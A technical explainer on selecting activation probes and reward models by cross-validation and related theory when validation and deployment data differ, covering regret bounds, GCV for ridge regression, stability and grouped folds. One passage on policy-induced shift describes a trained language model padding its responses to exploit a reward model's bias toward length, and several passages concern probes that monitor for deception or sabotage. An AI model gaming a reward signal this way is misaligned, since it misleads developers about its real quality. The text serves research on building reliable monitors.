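# Choosing probes and reward models on validation data that differ from deployment

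## What is being chosen, and on which data

Model selection is the choice of one fitted model from several candidates. The usual method is to set some data aside, fit each candidate on the rest, and keep the one with the lowest error on the held-out data. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, trace the idea to a 1931 psychology paper by Larson. The method assumes that the held-out data resemble the data on which the chosen model will be used.

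Developers of large language models use validation data to choose probes and reward models. A probe is a small classifier that detects something, such as deception or a malicious request, from a language model's internal states. A reward model scores the language model's responses, and developers use the scores to rank responses or train the language model. In both cases, the validation data often differ from the data seen in deployment. A developer may validate a probe on short prompts and then run it on very long ones, or validate a reward model on responses that the language model stops producing once it is trained against that reward model.

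### Probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a vector of numbers, its activation, typically with a few thousand entries. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They write the plain linear version as

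$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation of token $j$ at one fixed layer and $w$ is a vector of weights. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages over the prompt. Adding a constant $b$ and applying the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt if that number exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that best reproduce the labels of a training set. Probes are cheap because the language model computes the activations anyway.

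Many comparisons between probes use the AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, define it as the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount in deployment, the AUROC does not change, but the old threshold may start to flag a large share of harmless traffic.

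### Reward models

Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons: a person, or another model, sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives

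$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

A response that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points above should win about 88%. These percentages depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the comparisons, where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The common held-out measure is pairwise accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting one half.

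The score usually comes from a linear head on the language model, $r(x,y) = u^\top h_{x,y}$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the last layer's activation at the final token of the response. This has the same form as a probe whose layer and token are already chosen. If $h$ stayed fixed during training, Bradley–Terry training would be logistic regression on differences of activations, because the score difference is $u^\top(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-})$.

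In practice $h$ rarely stays fixed. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models to judge cultural propriety, fine-tunes the whole network together with the head, and the reward models of Razin and colleagues also have trainable backbones. The score is then not a linear function of any features that existed before training, and two candidates from different runs do not share the same features. Theory about linear models applies to the head, given the final $h$, but does not explain how fine-tuning produced that $h$. This matters because fine-tuning may itself make the features specific to the training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, report evidence consistent with this for reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels. Training on one preference dataset seems to move their representation toward features particular to that dataset.

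### The candidates

The formula for a linear probe leaves many choices open, including the layer, and each choice produces candidates to select from. *Telling FIBS* (2026), on detecting sabotage, keeps the language model frozen and fits a separate linear probe at each of six layers, between 30% and 90% of the way through the network. All six share one checkpoint, a snapshot from the course of training, chosen by their mean validation loss. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B because it had the highest AUROC across domains in an earlier analysis, so the layer was selected in someone else's study, on that study's data.

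Token pooling is another open point: Kantamneni and colleagues use the last token alone, where the formula above averages over all of them. Then there is the penalty on the size of the weights. In the regression setting of Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, the fitted coefficients minimise

$$\|y - Xb\|_2^2/n + \lambda\|b\|_2^2 ,$$

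where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ holds the outcomes and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty; a larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights toward zero. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten strengths of the corresponding penalty for logistic regression, spread over ten orders of magnitude. Random seeds multiply the candidates again. Kramár and colleagues train each probe design from 100 random starting points and keep the seed with the lowest validation loss. They do this for their linear probes as well, though the spread between seeds is a larger matter for non-linear ones.

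The training set may be the most important choice. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each training example combines a factual statement with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They varied the wording of the two instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, against 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. The layer's share is small partly because the sweep covered only layers 20, 25 and 31.

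The choices for reward models are similar, mainly the base model, the preference data, the seed and the checkpoint. Not every developer compares options for all of them. *CRISP*, for example, keeps the last checkpoint after two passes through the data.

### Risk, validation and regret

A model $f$ has loss $\ell(f; z)$ on an example $z$, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of $f$ on a distribution $D$ is its expected loss, $R_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\ell(f;z)]$. (Arlot and Celisse call this the loss of the fitted model, and use "risk" for how far it exceeds the lowest attainable value, averaged over training samples.) One minus the AUROC and one minus the pairwise accuracy also fit the definition of $R_D(f)$ if $z$ is a pair of examples.

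Nobody observes the risk directly, so developers estimate it. Hold-out validation splits the data once, fits the model on one part and averages the loss over the other. K-fold cross-validation splits the data into $K$ equal parts, fits the model $K$ times, each time leaving out a different part, and averages the losses on the parts left out. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the case where each part is a single example. For ridge regression and other linear smoothers, whose fitted values are a matrix times the observed outcomes, generalized cross-validation (GCV) approximates the leave-one-out estimate from a single fit. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method by the number of examples, using an 80/20 split above 128, six-fold cross-validation from 13 to 128, and leave-two-out from 4 to 12.

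All these schemes reuse one pool of data, so every fold comes from the same distribution as the training examples. Testing how a candidate behaves on a different distribution requires data from another source, however many folds are used.

Now let $V$ be the validation distribution, $Q$ the deployment distribution and $f_1,\dots,f_M$ the candidates. The developer picks $\hat\jmath$, the candidate with the lowest estimated risk on $V$. The oracle $j^*$ is the candidate with the lowest true risk on $Q$, which the developer does not know. The selection regret is the price of the difference:

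$$\text{regret} = R_Q(f_{\hat\jmath}) - R_Q(f_{j^*}) \ge 0 .$$

Regret is measured against the best candidate on the list, so if every candidate is poor, the chosen model can have zero regret and still be useless.

### Estimating an error and picking the better model

Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, separates two tasks for held-out data. Risk estimation is estimating how large a model's error will be, and model selection is finding the candidate with the smallest error. A method can do either task well and still do the other badly.

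In *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, Wager (2019) fitted two standard prediction methods, regression forests and boosting, to 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,600 points each. Forests were noticeably more accurate on fresh data. But the histograms of the two methods' cross-validated errors almost completely overlapped, so it was hard to tell from a single figure which method had produced it. When Wager instead subtracted one method's error from the other's within each dataset, the difference consistently favoured forests.

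The explanation is a short piece of algebra. Let $\mu(X)$ be the best possible prediction of $Y$ from $X$. Under squared error, the cross-validated error of a method splits into three terms:

- the average of $(Y_i - \mu(X_i))^2$, which is noise in the outcomes and is identical for every method;
- the method's own excess error, the average squared distance between its predictions and $\mu$;
- a cross-term between the two.

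Suppose the root-mean-square excess error shrinks with the sample size $n$ as $n^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 1/4 and 1/2. The noise average then fluctuates by about $n^{-1/2}$, the excess error is about $n^{-2\gamma}$, and the cross-term is at most about $n^{-1/2-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 1/3$ and a million examples, these are, up to constants, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. The excess error is ten times smaller than the noise, so the figure for any one method is nearly uninformative about that method. Subtracting one method's figure from another's cancels the shared noise exactly, and the remaining difference in excess error is ten times larger than the cross-term. Wager proves that in this regime the probability of picking the better method tends to one.

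Selection can also succeed when the error estimate is biased. If ten candidates all have a true error of 10%, their validation errors will scatter around 10%, and the lowest will probably be below it. The winner's validation score then makes it look better than it is, but the regret is zero because all ten are equally good. Arlot and Celisse write that, for selection, the difference between two candidates' estimates should have the same sign as the difference between their true losses when the candidates are near the oracle. They also cite experiments by Breiman and Spector in which leave-one-out gave the best risk estimates but 10-fold cross-validation led to better selections.

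Wager's argument assumes that all the data come from one distribution, but it suggests asking whether a change of distribution alters how the candidates rank. If the change raises every candidate's error by the same amount, validation error underestimates deployment error, but the same candidate is still the best choice.

### Three distributions and how they differ

Training, validation and deployment data can come from three different distributions, as they do by design in the work of Kramár and colleagues. Their training data contain short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The validation data contain only short prompts, and none of the harmless ones involve coding. The test data, which stand in for deployment, add jailbreaks and prompts of up to about a million tokens, and their short harmless prompts are all about cybersecurity or coding. Training on long prompts takes a lot of compute,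 and a separate validation distribution keeps the developers from tuning the threshold on the distribution used to test it.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method by validation AUROC, and they note that this procedure relies on validation data that represent the test data. When they tested probes on altered inputs, such as prompts in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, they dropped the procedure and compared two fixed methods.

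Patil and colleagues distinguish two basic changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, the owner of an ice-cream kiosk learns in April how sales depend on temperature and uses that rule in July, when days are hotter but customers respond to temperature as before. Under regression shift, the relation changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, as when a rival kiosk opens next door and sales on a 25-degree day fall by half. Patil and colleagues call the combination of both changes joint shift. Moving a reward model from one preference dataset to another probably involves joint shift, since prompts, response styles and annotation rules may all differ, as Le and colleagues point out.

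Policy-induced shift occurs when training a language model (the "policy") against a reward model changes the responses that the reward model has to score. For example, if longer responses tended to be better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn to favor length. The policy may then learn to pad its responses until they no longer resemble that data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers fit the reward model to responses from the initial policy, then apply it to a policy that moves further from that starting point as training goes on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the resulting mismatch in prediction quality the reward-model generalization gap.

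The gap between average reward and true accuracy can be small even on answers not used to calibrate the reward. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the difference on such answers stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 through 100 steps of training.

The classification of a policy-induced shift depends on whether it is described in terms of whole responses or single features. For whole responses it is covariate shift, because the policy changes how often a response appears but not how people judge it. For a single feature such as length it can be regression shift, because length was associated with quality in the old responses but is associated with padding in the new ones. This distinction affects which theoretical guarantees apply to a linear model, since the model uses only the features it is given.

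### A worked example

Suppose a developer measures the error of three probes on validation data. The probes' deployment errors, which the developer would not know when choosing, are listed beside their validation errors. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Validation error | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|
| A: layer 12, light penalty | 4% | 15% |
| B: layer 20, light penalty | 6% | 11% |
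| C: layer 20, heavy penalty | 9% | 12% |

The developer picks A. The oracle choice is B, so the selection regret is 15 − 11 = 4 percentage points. The risk estimate for A is off by 11 points, because A's error was 4% in validation and 15% in deployment. If the deployment errors had been 15%, 17% and 20%, the estimate for A would still have been off by 11 points, but the regret would have been zero.

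## When cross-validation picks a near-optimal linear model

Every guarantee in this section assumes that validation and deployment data come from the same distribution, so $V = Q$. Regret then arises only because the developer sees a finite sample, and the theory bounds this regret. Selection needs further assumptions when the two distributions differ.

### A fixed list of candidates

Suppose a developer has $M$ fitted probes and $n$ held-out examples that played no part in fitting them. Let $R(f_j)$ be the risk of candidate $j$ and $\hat R(f_j)$ its average loss on the held-out examples. The regret splits into three differences:

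$$R(f_{\hat\jmath}) - R(f_{j^*}) = \big[R(f_{\hat\jmath}) - \hat R(f_{\hat\jmath})\big] + \big[\hat R(f_{\hat\jmath}) - \hat R(f_{j^*})\big] + \big[\hat R(f_{j^*}) - R(f_{j^*})\big].$$

The middle difference is at most zero, because $\hat\jmath$ has the lowest held-out loss on the list. Each of the other two is at most the largest estimation error of any candidate, so

$$\text{regret} \le 2\max_j \big|\hat R(f_j) - R(f_j)\big| .$$

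This holds for any kind of model and any list. What remains is to bound the largest error.

Assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the examples are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, then gives $P(|\hat R(f_j) - R(f_j)| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$ for each candidate. The chance that at least one of the $M$ candidates misses by $t$ or more is at most the sum of these probabilities, $2Me^{-2nt^2}$. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

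$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For 100 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.129 with 1,000 held-out examples and 0.041 with 10,000. If the loss is the error rate, the chosen probe is within 12.9 or 4.1 percentage points of the best one, with 95% confidence. The number of candidates matters much less than the number of examples. With 2,000 candidates, as in the sweep by Natarajan and colleagues, the bound at 1,000 examples rises only to 0.150. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

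The bound is usually pessimistic because it includes noise that the candidates share, which cancels when they are compared on the same examples. Wager describes this cancellation for squared error, and it also occurs for error rates. Suppose two probes are each wrong on about 10% of the same 1,000 prompts but disagree on only 40 of them. Their losses on the other 960 prompts are equal and cancel. The difference between their error rates then has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if each probe had been scored on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. McNemar's test, which Wager mentions as a common recommendation for comparing two classifiers, uses only the examples on which they disagree.

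In the setting described earlier, Wager proves that a single cross-validated error has the same limiting distribution for every method. An analyst who knew the ideal predictor's error would estimate any method's error better by using that value instead. Comparing two methods requires that one converges faster, or that both converge at the same rate with clearly different constants.

### The oracle inequality for several splits

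The finite-candidate bound covers one split and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, prove a result that covers repeated splits and can shrink like $1/n$. They compare the procedure that cross-validation picks with an oracle that knows the true risk of every procedure, averaged over the splits. Let $n_1$ be the number of held-out examples in each split, and let $R$ now be the excess risk, the amount by which the risk exceeds the lowest attainable one. In the form with the fastest rate, for any $\varepsilon > 0$,

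$$\mathbb{E}R(f_{\hat\jmath}) \le (1+2\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}R(f_{j^*}) + (1+\varepsilon)\,\frac{16\ln(1+M)}{n_1}\,\sup_f\left[B(f) + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{v(f)}{R(f)}\right].$$

Here $B(f)$ and $v(f)$ bound the size and variance of the excess loss of $f$. For a bounded loss, they can be its maximum and 1.5 times its mean square.

The fast rate is available if the ratio $v(f)/R(f)$ stays finite. This happens when the difference between a nearly optimal model's loss and the optimal loss has little variance, which makes good models easy to compare. Van der Vaart and colleagues show that squared error meets this condition when predictions are bounded and the noise has light tails. For the error rate, whether the condition holds depends on how often the true probability of a positive label is close to one half. If that probability stays away from one half, the last term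 shrinks like $1/n$. In the worst case, the last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and then $\varepsilon$ can be zero.

The inequality's rate is more useful than its constants. With 100 candidates, the error rate as loss, noise-free labels and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the last term of the inequality is about 0.61 for 1,000 held-out examples, almost five times the finite-candidate bound of 0.129. It is about 0.061 for 10,000 examples, still above the finite-candidate bound, and about 0.006 for 100,000, below the finite-candidate bound of 0.013. Even then, the inequality doubles the oracle's excess error.

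The proof of the inequality assumes that a fixed fraction of the data is held out, so it does not cover leave-one-out cross-validation. Developers also often refit the winning procedure on all the data, but the inequality applies to the models trained on the training part of each split and does not directly bound the risk of the refitted model.

The proof also makes no use of similarity between candidates. Choosing among all subsets of $D$ variables means choosing among $2^D$ candidates, so the logarithm of the number of candidates grows like $D$, and van der Vaart and colleagues point out that their result then gives no useful conclusion. A ridge penalty would be even worse, because $\lambda$ can take infinitely many values. But nearby values of $\lambda$ give almost the same fit, and a theory made for ridge regression can use that.

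### Ridge regression with more features than examples

A probe on a layer with 4,000 activations and 500 labelled prompts has more features than examples. Without a penalty, a least-squares fit can pass through every training label exactly, so its training error is zero whatever its true error. GCV corrects the training error for this. With $y$ for the vector of observed outcomes and $S_\lambda$ for the matrix that turns it into the fitted values of ridge regression,

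$$\mathrm{GCV}(\lambda) = \frac{\|y - S_\lambda y\|_2^2/n}{\big(1 - \mathrm{tr}(S_\lambda)/n\big)^2}, \qquad S_\lambda = X\big(X^\top X/n + \lambda I\big)^{+}X^\top/n ,$$

where $^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which extends the matrix inverse to matrices that have none. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(S_\lambda)$ measures how many parameters the fit effectively uses, and it falls as $\lambda$ rises. If 500 examples support 250 effective parameters and the training error is 0.05, GCV divides 0.05 by $(1-0.5)^2$ and returns 0.20. Exact leave-one-out cross-validation would divide each residual by its own factor, one minus the diagonal entry of $S_\lambda$. GCV uses the average of those entries for all of them. At $\lambda = 0$ with more features than examples, both the residuals and the denominator are zero, and GCV takes the limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

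Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, proves that this correction works in high dimensions even if the true relation is slightly non-linear. The setting has $n$ independent examples and $p$ features, which grow together so that $p/n$ tends to a constant $\gamma$ other than 1. The main assumptions are these:

- The noise in the outcome is independent of the inputs, has mean zero, and has slightly more than four finite moments.
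- The inputs are a linear transformation of standardised variables that also have slightly more than four finite moments.
- The variance of the inputs in every direction stays between two positive constants.
- The mean squared gap between the true regression function and its best linear approximation tends to zero.

Let $R(\lambda)$ be the expected squared error on a new example from the same distribution, given the training data. Theorem 1 states that, over a closed interval $\Lambda$ of penalties,

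$$\sup_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\big|\mathrm{GCV}(\lambda) - R(\lambda)\big| \to 0 \quad\text{almost surely.}$$

The supremum is essential. The selected penalty depends on the data, so accuracy at each fixed $\lambda$ would not be enough. Shinkyu shows that GCV, the risk and their derivatives stay bounded on $\Lambda$. The gap between GCV and the risk therefore cannot change abruptly from one penalty to the next, and convergence at each penalty extends to the whole interval. The three-part argument for a fixed list then carries over, with the supremum in place of the maximum. If $\hat\lambda$ minimises GCV and $\lambda^*$ minimises the risk,

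$$0 \le R(\hat\lambda) - R(\lambda^*) \le 2\sup_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\big|\mathrm{GCV}(\lambda) - R(\lambda)\big| \to 0 .$$

The regret is at most twice the largest estimation error, and it vanishes in the limit. How fast it vanishes, the theorem leaves open.

The proof builds on a 2021 theorem by Pratik Patil and co-authors. As Shinkyu explains, that theorem makes the same assumptions about noise and inputs but requires an exactly linear regression function. A 2022 theorem by Patil and co-authors drops the linear model but requires the outcome to have bounded moments of order above four. Shinkyu needs only a bounded second moment of the outcome, and so covers some functions that the 2022 theorem excludes, such as a linear function plus a spike of height $p$ that occurs with probability $1/p^3$. The spike's mean square is $1/p$, which goes to zero as $p$ grows, but its fourth moment is $p$,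 which is unbounded.

For a ridge probe trained on labels of 0 and 1, the 2022 theorem probably fits better. The variance of such a label depends on the probability that it is 1, and therefore on the input, which conflicts with Shinkyu's assumption of independent noise. The labels are bounded, so all their moments are too.

Shinkyu checked the theory in simulations with 100 training examples and between 10 and 4,000 features. All pairs of features had the same mild correlation, and the noise had variance 1, so no method could have an expected error below 1. The candidate penalties were zero and 100 other values, some negative, since the best penalty can be negative when there are many features. The table gives the average squared error over 100 repetitions when the true relationship was linear. The optimal penalty is the one with the lowest error on the 1,000 test points.

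| Features | Optimal penalty | Penalty chosen by GCV | Difference | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.098 | 1.118 | 0.020 | 1.122 |
| 90 | 1.395 | 1.414 | 0.019 | 11.666 |
| 110 | 1.394 | 1.528 | 0.134 | 11.046 |
| 200 | 1.340 | 1.364 | 0.024 | 2.091 |
| 1,000 | 1.182 | 1.192 | 0.010 | 1.193 |
| 4,000 | 1.116 | 1.118 | 0.002 | 1.129 |

GCV came close to the optimum except at 110 features, near the point $p = n$ that the theorem excludes. Leave-one-out cross-validation did a little better there, with an error of 1.496. Adding a non-linear term to the true relationship raised all the errors but didn't change the pattern. In the worse of the two non-linear cases, GCV's error at 110 features was 0.206 above the optimum. With 2,000 features and one of the non-linear terms, the optimal penalty was slightly positive on average and GCV's choice was slightly negative, but the errors were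 close, at 1.396 for the optimal penalty and 1.403 for GCV's. The selected penalty can therefore differ from the best one, even in sign, while barely increasing the error.

These inputs were Gaussian with a simple covariance. Real networks' activations are less regular and often vary far more in some directions than in others. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early test on such features. It applied kernel regression, a relative of ridge regression, to kernels derived from large image networks such as ResNet-50. GCV accurately predicted the error on new images, even though the models had far more parameters than examples. Most of the theoretical formulas tested missed the qualitative behaviour. The networks classified images, so the result supports GCV on neural features in general but does not test it on language-model activations.

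### Predicting well and finding the true variables

A selector with almost no regret can still pick the wrong set of variables. Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, studies least-squares models that use different subsets of the available variables. A model is correct if its variables can express the true mean of the outcome, so adding useless variables to a correct model leaves it correct. Shao distinguishes a selector that picks the best model with probability tending to one from a selector whose loss, divided by the lowest loss among the candidate models, tends to one.

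Mallows' $C_p$, a classical criterion, adds a penalty of $2\sigma^2$ for each variable, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. If one candidate contains exactly the right variables and the other adds one useless variable, the criterion picks the larger model when the extra variable lowers the sum of squared residuals by more than $2\sigma^2$. With normal noise and known $\sigma^2$, the reduction divided by $\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 2 about 16% of the time, whether there are 100 examples or a million. Shao showed in 1993 that leave-one-out cross-validation fails in the same way.

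Averaged over all samples, the mistake adds only about $0.57\sigma^2/n$ to the loss, or 0.0006 for $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 1,000 examples. But the loss of the right model also shrinks like $1/n$, so the addition doesn't vanish relative to it, and $C_p$ meets neither of Shao's standards in this example.

Lei's general explanation is that both models have estimation errors of order $1/\sqrt n$, and a validation sample of order $n$ is too small to separate them reliably. This is the excluded case $\gamma = 1/2$ in Wager's decomposition, where the excess error and the cross-term both shrink like $1/n$, so the noise in the comparison stays as large as the difference in error between the models.

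Cross-validation can find the true variables if it trains on a fraction of the data that shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows and validates on the rest. A penalty per variable that grows with $n$ also works. Both methods can make predictions worse. In Shao's example, the data come in groups, and the choice is between one common mean and a separate mean for each group. If the number of groups grows and each group stays small, a criterion with a growing penalty eventually chooses the common mean even when the groups differ. $C_p$, which has a lighter penalty, chooses well in this case. Similarly, Li showed in 1987 that $C_p$ and leave-one-out cross-validation are asymptotically as good as the best candidate when the candidates are linear approximations to an unknown curve.

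Choosing a probe is more like Li's setting than like the search for true variables. A developer has little reason to think that deception is an exactly linear function of a few activations, and a monitor only needs a good approximation. The same results limit what a sweep over layers can show. If the probes at layers 18 and 20 are about equally accurate, a developer may be able to pick either on validation data with little regret, but the choice is poor evidence that the language model represents the property at that layer.

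### Stability

Lei's survey derives guarantees from another property, stability, which means that a fitting procedure gives nearly the same result when one training example changes. One version looks at the loss on a fresh example and measures how much it typically moves when a single training example disappears. Call that change $\epsilon_n$. If the loss never exceeds $B$ in absolute value, Lei shows, following work by Bousquet and Elisseeff from 2002, that the leave-one-out estimate $\hat R_{\text{loo}}$ satisfies

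$$\mathbb{E}\big(\hat R_{\text{loo}} - R\big)^2 \le \frac{B^2}{n} + 6B\epsilon_n ,$$

where $R$ is the risk of the model fitted to all $n$ examples. With $B = 1$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon_n = 0.001$, the root-mean-square error of the estimate is at most 0.084. Unlike the oracle inequality, this result applies to the refitted model that a developer would deploy. It also shows how a ridge penalty helps validation: the penalty limits how far one example can move the weights and so lowers $\epsilon_n$.

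A stronger condition gives a selection guarantee. Suppose that replacing any one training example can never change the loss on another example by more than $\epsilon_n$. Lei shows that the leave-one-out estimate then concentrates around the procedure's average risk. Summing the failure probabilities over $M$ procedures, as for the fixed list, bounds every estimation error by

$$(B + n\epsilon_n)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

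If $\epsilon_n = 1/n$ and $B = 1$, this is twice the error in the finite-candidate bound, even though there is no separate held-out set. If $\epsilon_n$ shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, the bound does not shrink. Low average error in the estimate therefore requires much less stability than a guarantee that holds for every candidate at once.

Lei's result on picking the better of two regression methods under squared error also assumes that, with high probability, the worse method's excess risk exceeds the better one's by at least a constant proportion. Without such a gap, the selector may keep choosing the worse method, but the two methods then have nearly equal risk.

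Stability can also help select a model. For each candidate, Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, remove one fold at a time, refit, and average the absolute change in loss over all examples. They take the largest of these averages as the candidate's instability. They prove an upper bound on test error that grows with both the $k$-fold cross-validation error and the instability, so of two candidates with equal cross-validation error, the more stable one has the better guarantee. Their method minimises the cross-validation error plus a weight times the instability, and chooses the weight in an outer round of cross-validation.

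On 13 regression datasets, the method lowered average test error by 5.6% for sparse regression and 6.8% for decision trees, compared with ordinary $k$-fold selection. In a simplified ridge model, Cory-Wright and Gómez prove that the stability term reduces expected error when the signal is weak relative to the noise but increases it when the signal is strong. Their simulation with 20 examples and 20 features showed gains of up to 6% at low signal and losses of up to 2% at high signal.

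### Logistic loss and AUROC

The ridge theorems concern squared error, but most probes minimise logistic loss and most comparisons between them use AUROC. Logistic loss grows without limit as the probability given to the correct label approaches zero, so the finite-candidate bound requires a cap on the loss. If every probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99, the loss is at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ and the bound grows by that factor, from 0.129 to 0.59 for 100 candidates and 1,000 examples. The Bradley–Terry loss of reward models is also unbounded. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because each comparison contributes a loss of 0, ½ or 1.

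Van der Vaart and colleagues work out the oracle inequality for squared error, absolute error and classification error, but not for logistic loss. Their general condition does hold for logistic loss if the true log-odds and every probe's log-odds stay within fixed limits. The excess loss then grows at least as fast as the squared distance from the true log-odds, and the mean square of the excess loss grows no faster than that squared distance, which gives the $1/n$ rate. The stability results also extend to logistic loss, which Lei lists among the examples, as long as the fitted probe is stable and its loss has suitable bounds, but Lei's theorem on choosing the better of two methods is for squared error.

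GCV has no such extension because its formula needs fitted values that are a fixed matrix times the labels, and logistic regression does not produce them. Neither Shinkyu's theorem nor those by Patil and co-authors show that any shortcut of this kind selects the best penalty for a logistic probe. A developer can still use ordinary cross-validation, which has the guarantees for fixed lists and several splits.

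AUROC is harder because it is not an average over single examples. Each term compares a positive example with a negative one, and one example appears in many comparisons, so the terms depend on each other. The oracle inequality and Lei's results, both of which add up losses on single examples, do not apply as they stand. The finite-candidate bound does, through an argument that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let $m$ be the number of examples in the smaller class. Match each of them with a different example of the larger class, and the $m$ comparisons are independent. The AUROC is the average of this quantity over all possible matchings, and averaging cannot weaken the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the AUROC of the chosen probe is therefore within

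$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the best on the list. What counts is the size of the smaller class. A validation set with 100 attacks and 9,900 harmless prompts gives a bound of 0.41 for 100 candidates, ten times the bound on error rate with 10,000 examples.

A guarantee for one measure also does not transfer to another, so a developer who cares about AUROC has a guarantee only when selecting on AUROC. Suppose the labels are $-1$ and $+1$ and a heavier penalty shrinks every score to a tenth of its size. The examples stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, but the squared error may change a great deal. GCV could then give one penalty a much better score even though both probes detect equally well.

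### Correlated examples

All the guarantees so far also assume independent examples, and that assumption can fail without any change of distribution. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) analyses ridge regression when training examples resemble their neighbours, as in a time series. In the main experiment, the correlation between two examples decays exponentially with the number of steps between them. GCV works when the decay length is 0.01 steps, which makes the examples practically independent. At 100 steps, it misjudges the risk and no longer finds the best penalty, and an older correction for correlated noise also fails.

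Correlated examples carry less independent information than their number suggests, so the usual factor is wrong. Atanasov and colleagues derive a new factor and call the result CorrGCV. It becomes exact as the numbers of examples and features grow, and in their experiments only it found the best penalty under strong correlation. But it requires an estimate of how the examples correlate, and it assumes that the noise correlates in the same way as the inputs. They show that if the noise correlates differently, or if the test inputs have a different covariance from the training inputs, training error is no longer proportional to test error and no correction of this type exists.

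Correlation between training and validation examples causes another error, which also affects ordinary cross-validation. A held-out point close to the training data is easier to predict than an independent one. Atanasov and colleagues find that the risk on such a point is roughly $(1-\rho)$ times the risk on an independent point, where $\rho$ is the share of the held-out point's variance that the training inputs explain. If correlation decays exponentially with decay length $\xi$, a point $\tau$ steps after the end of the training data has $\rho = e^{-2\tau/\xi}$. With $\xi = 100$ and $\tau = 5$, the measured risk is about a tenth of the risk on independent data.

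### Keeping related examples in one fold

Many examples in probe datasets are related in this way. Tokens from one prompt share a topic and a writer, and several prompts may come from one template or scenario. If random folds split these between training and validation, a probe can score well by recognising the scenario. The solution is to assign whole groups to folds, keeping all the tokens of a prompt together, and all the prompts from a scenario too if deployment will bring new scenarios. In deception data where the same factual statement appears with an honest and a deceptive instruction, both versions belong in the same fold. Holding out an entire domain is a stronger measure, meant for a change of distribution.

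In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) used grouped folds to choose probes that detect vulnerable code. The training data consist of Python functions before and after a security fix. For each of five language models, Wiryadi compared layers, four ways of pooling tokens and three penalty strengths, and kept the combination with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation. All code from a repository went into the same fold, and the final evaluation set contained only other repositories, so no probe was scored on code from a project it had trained on.

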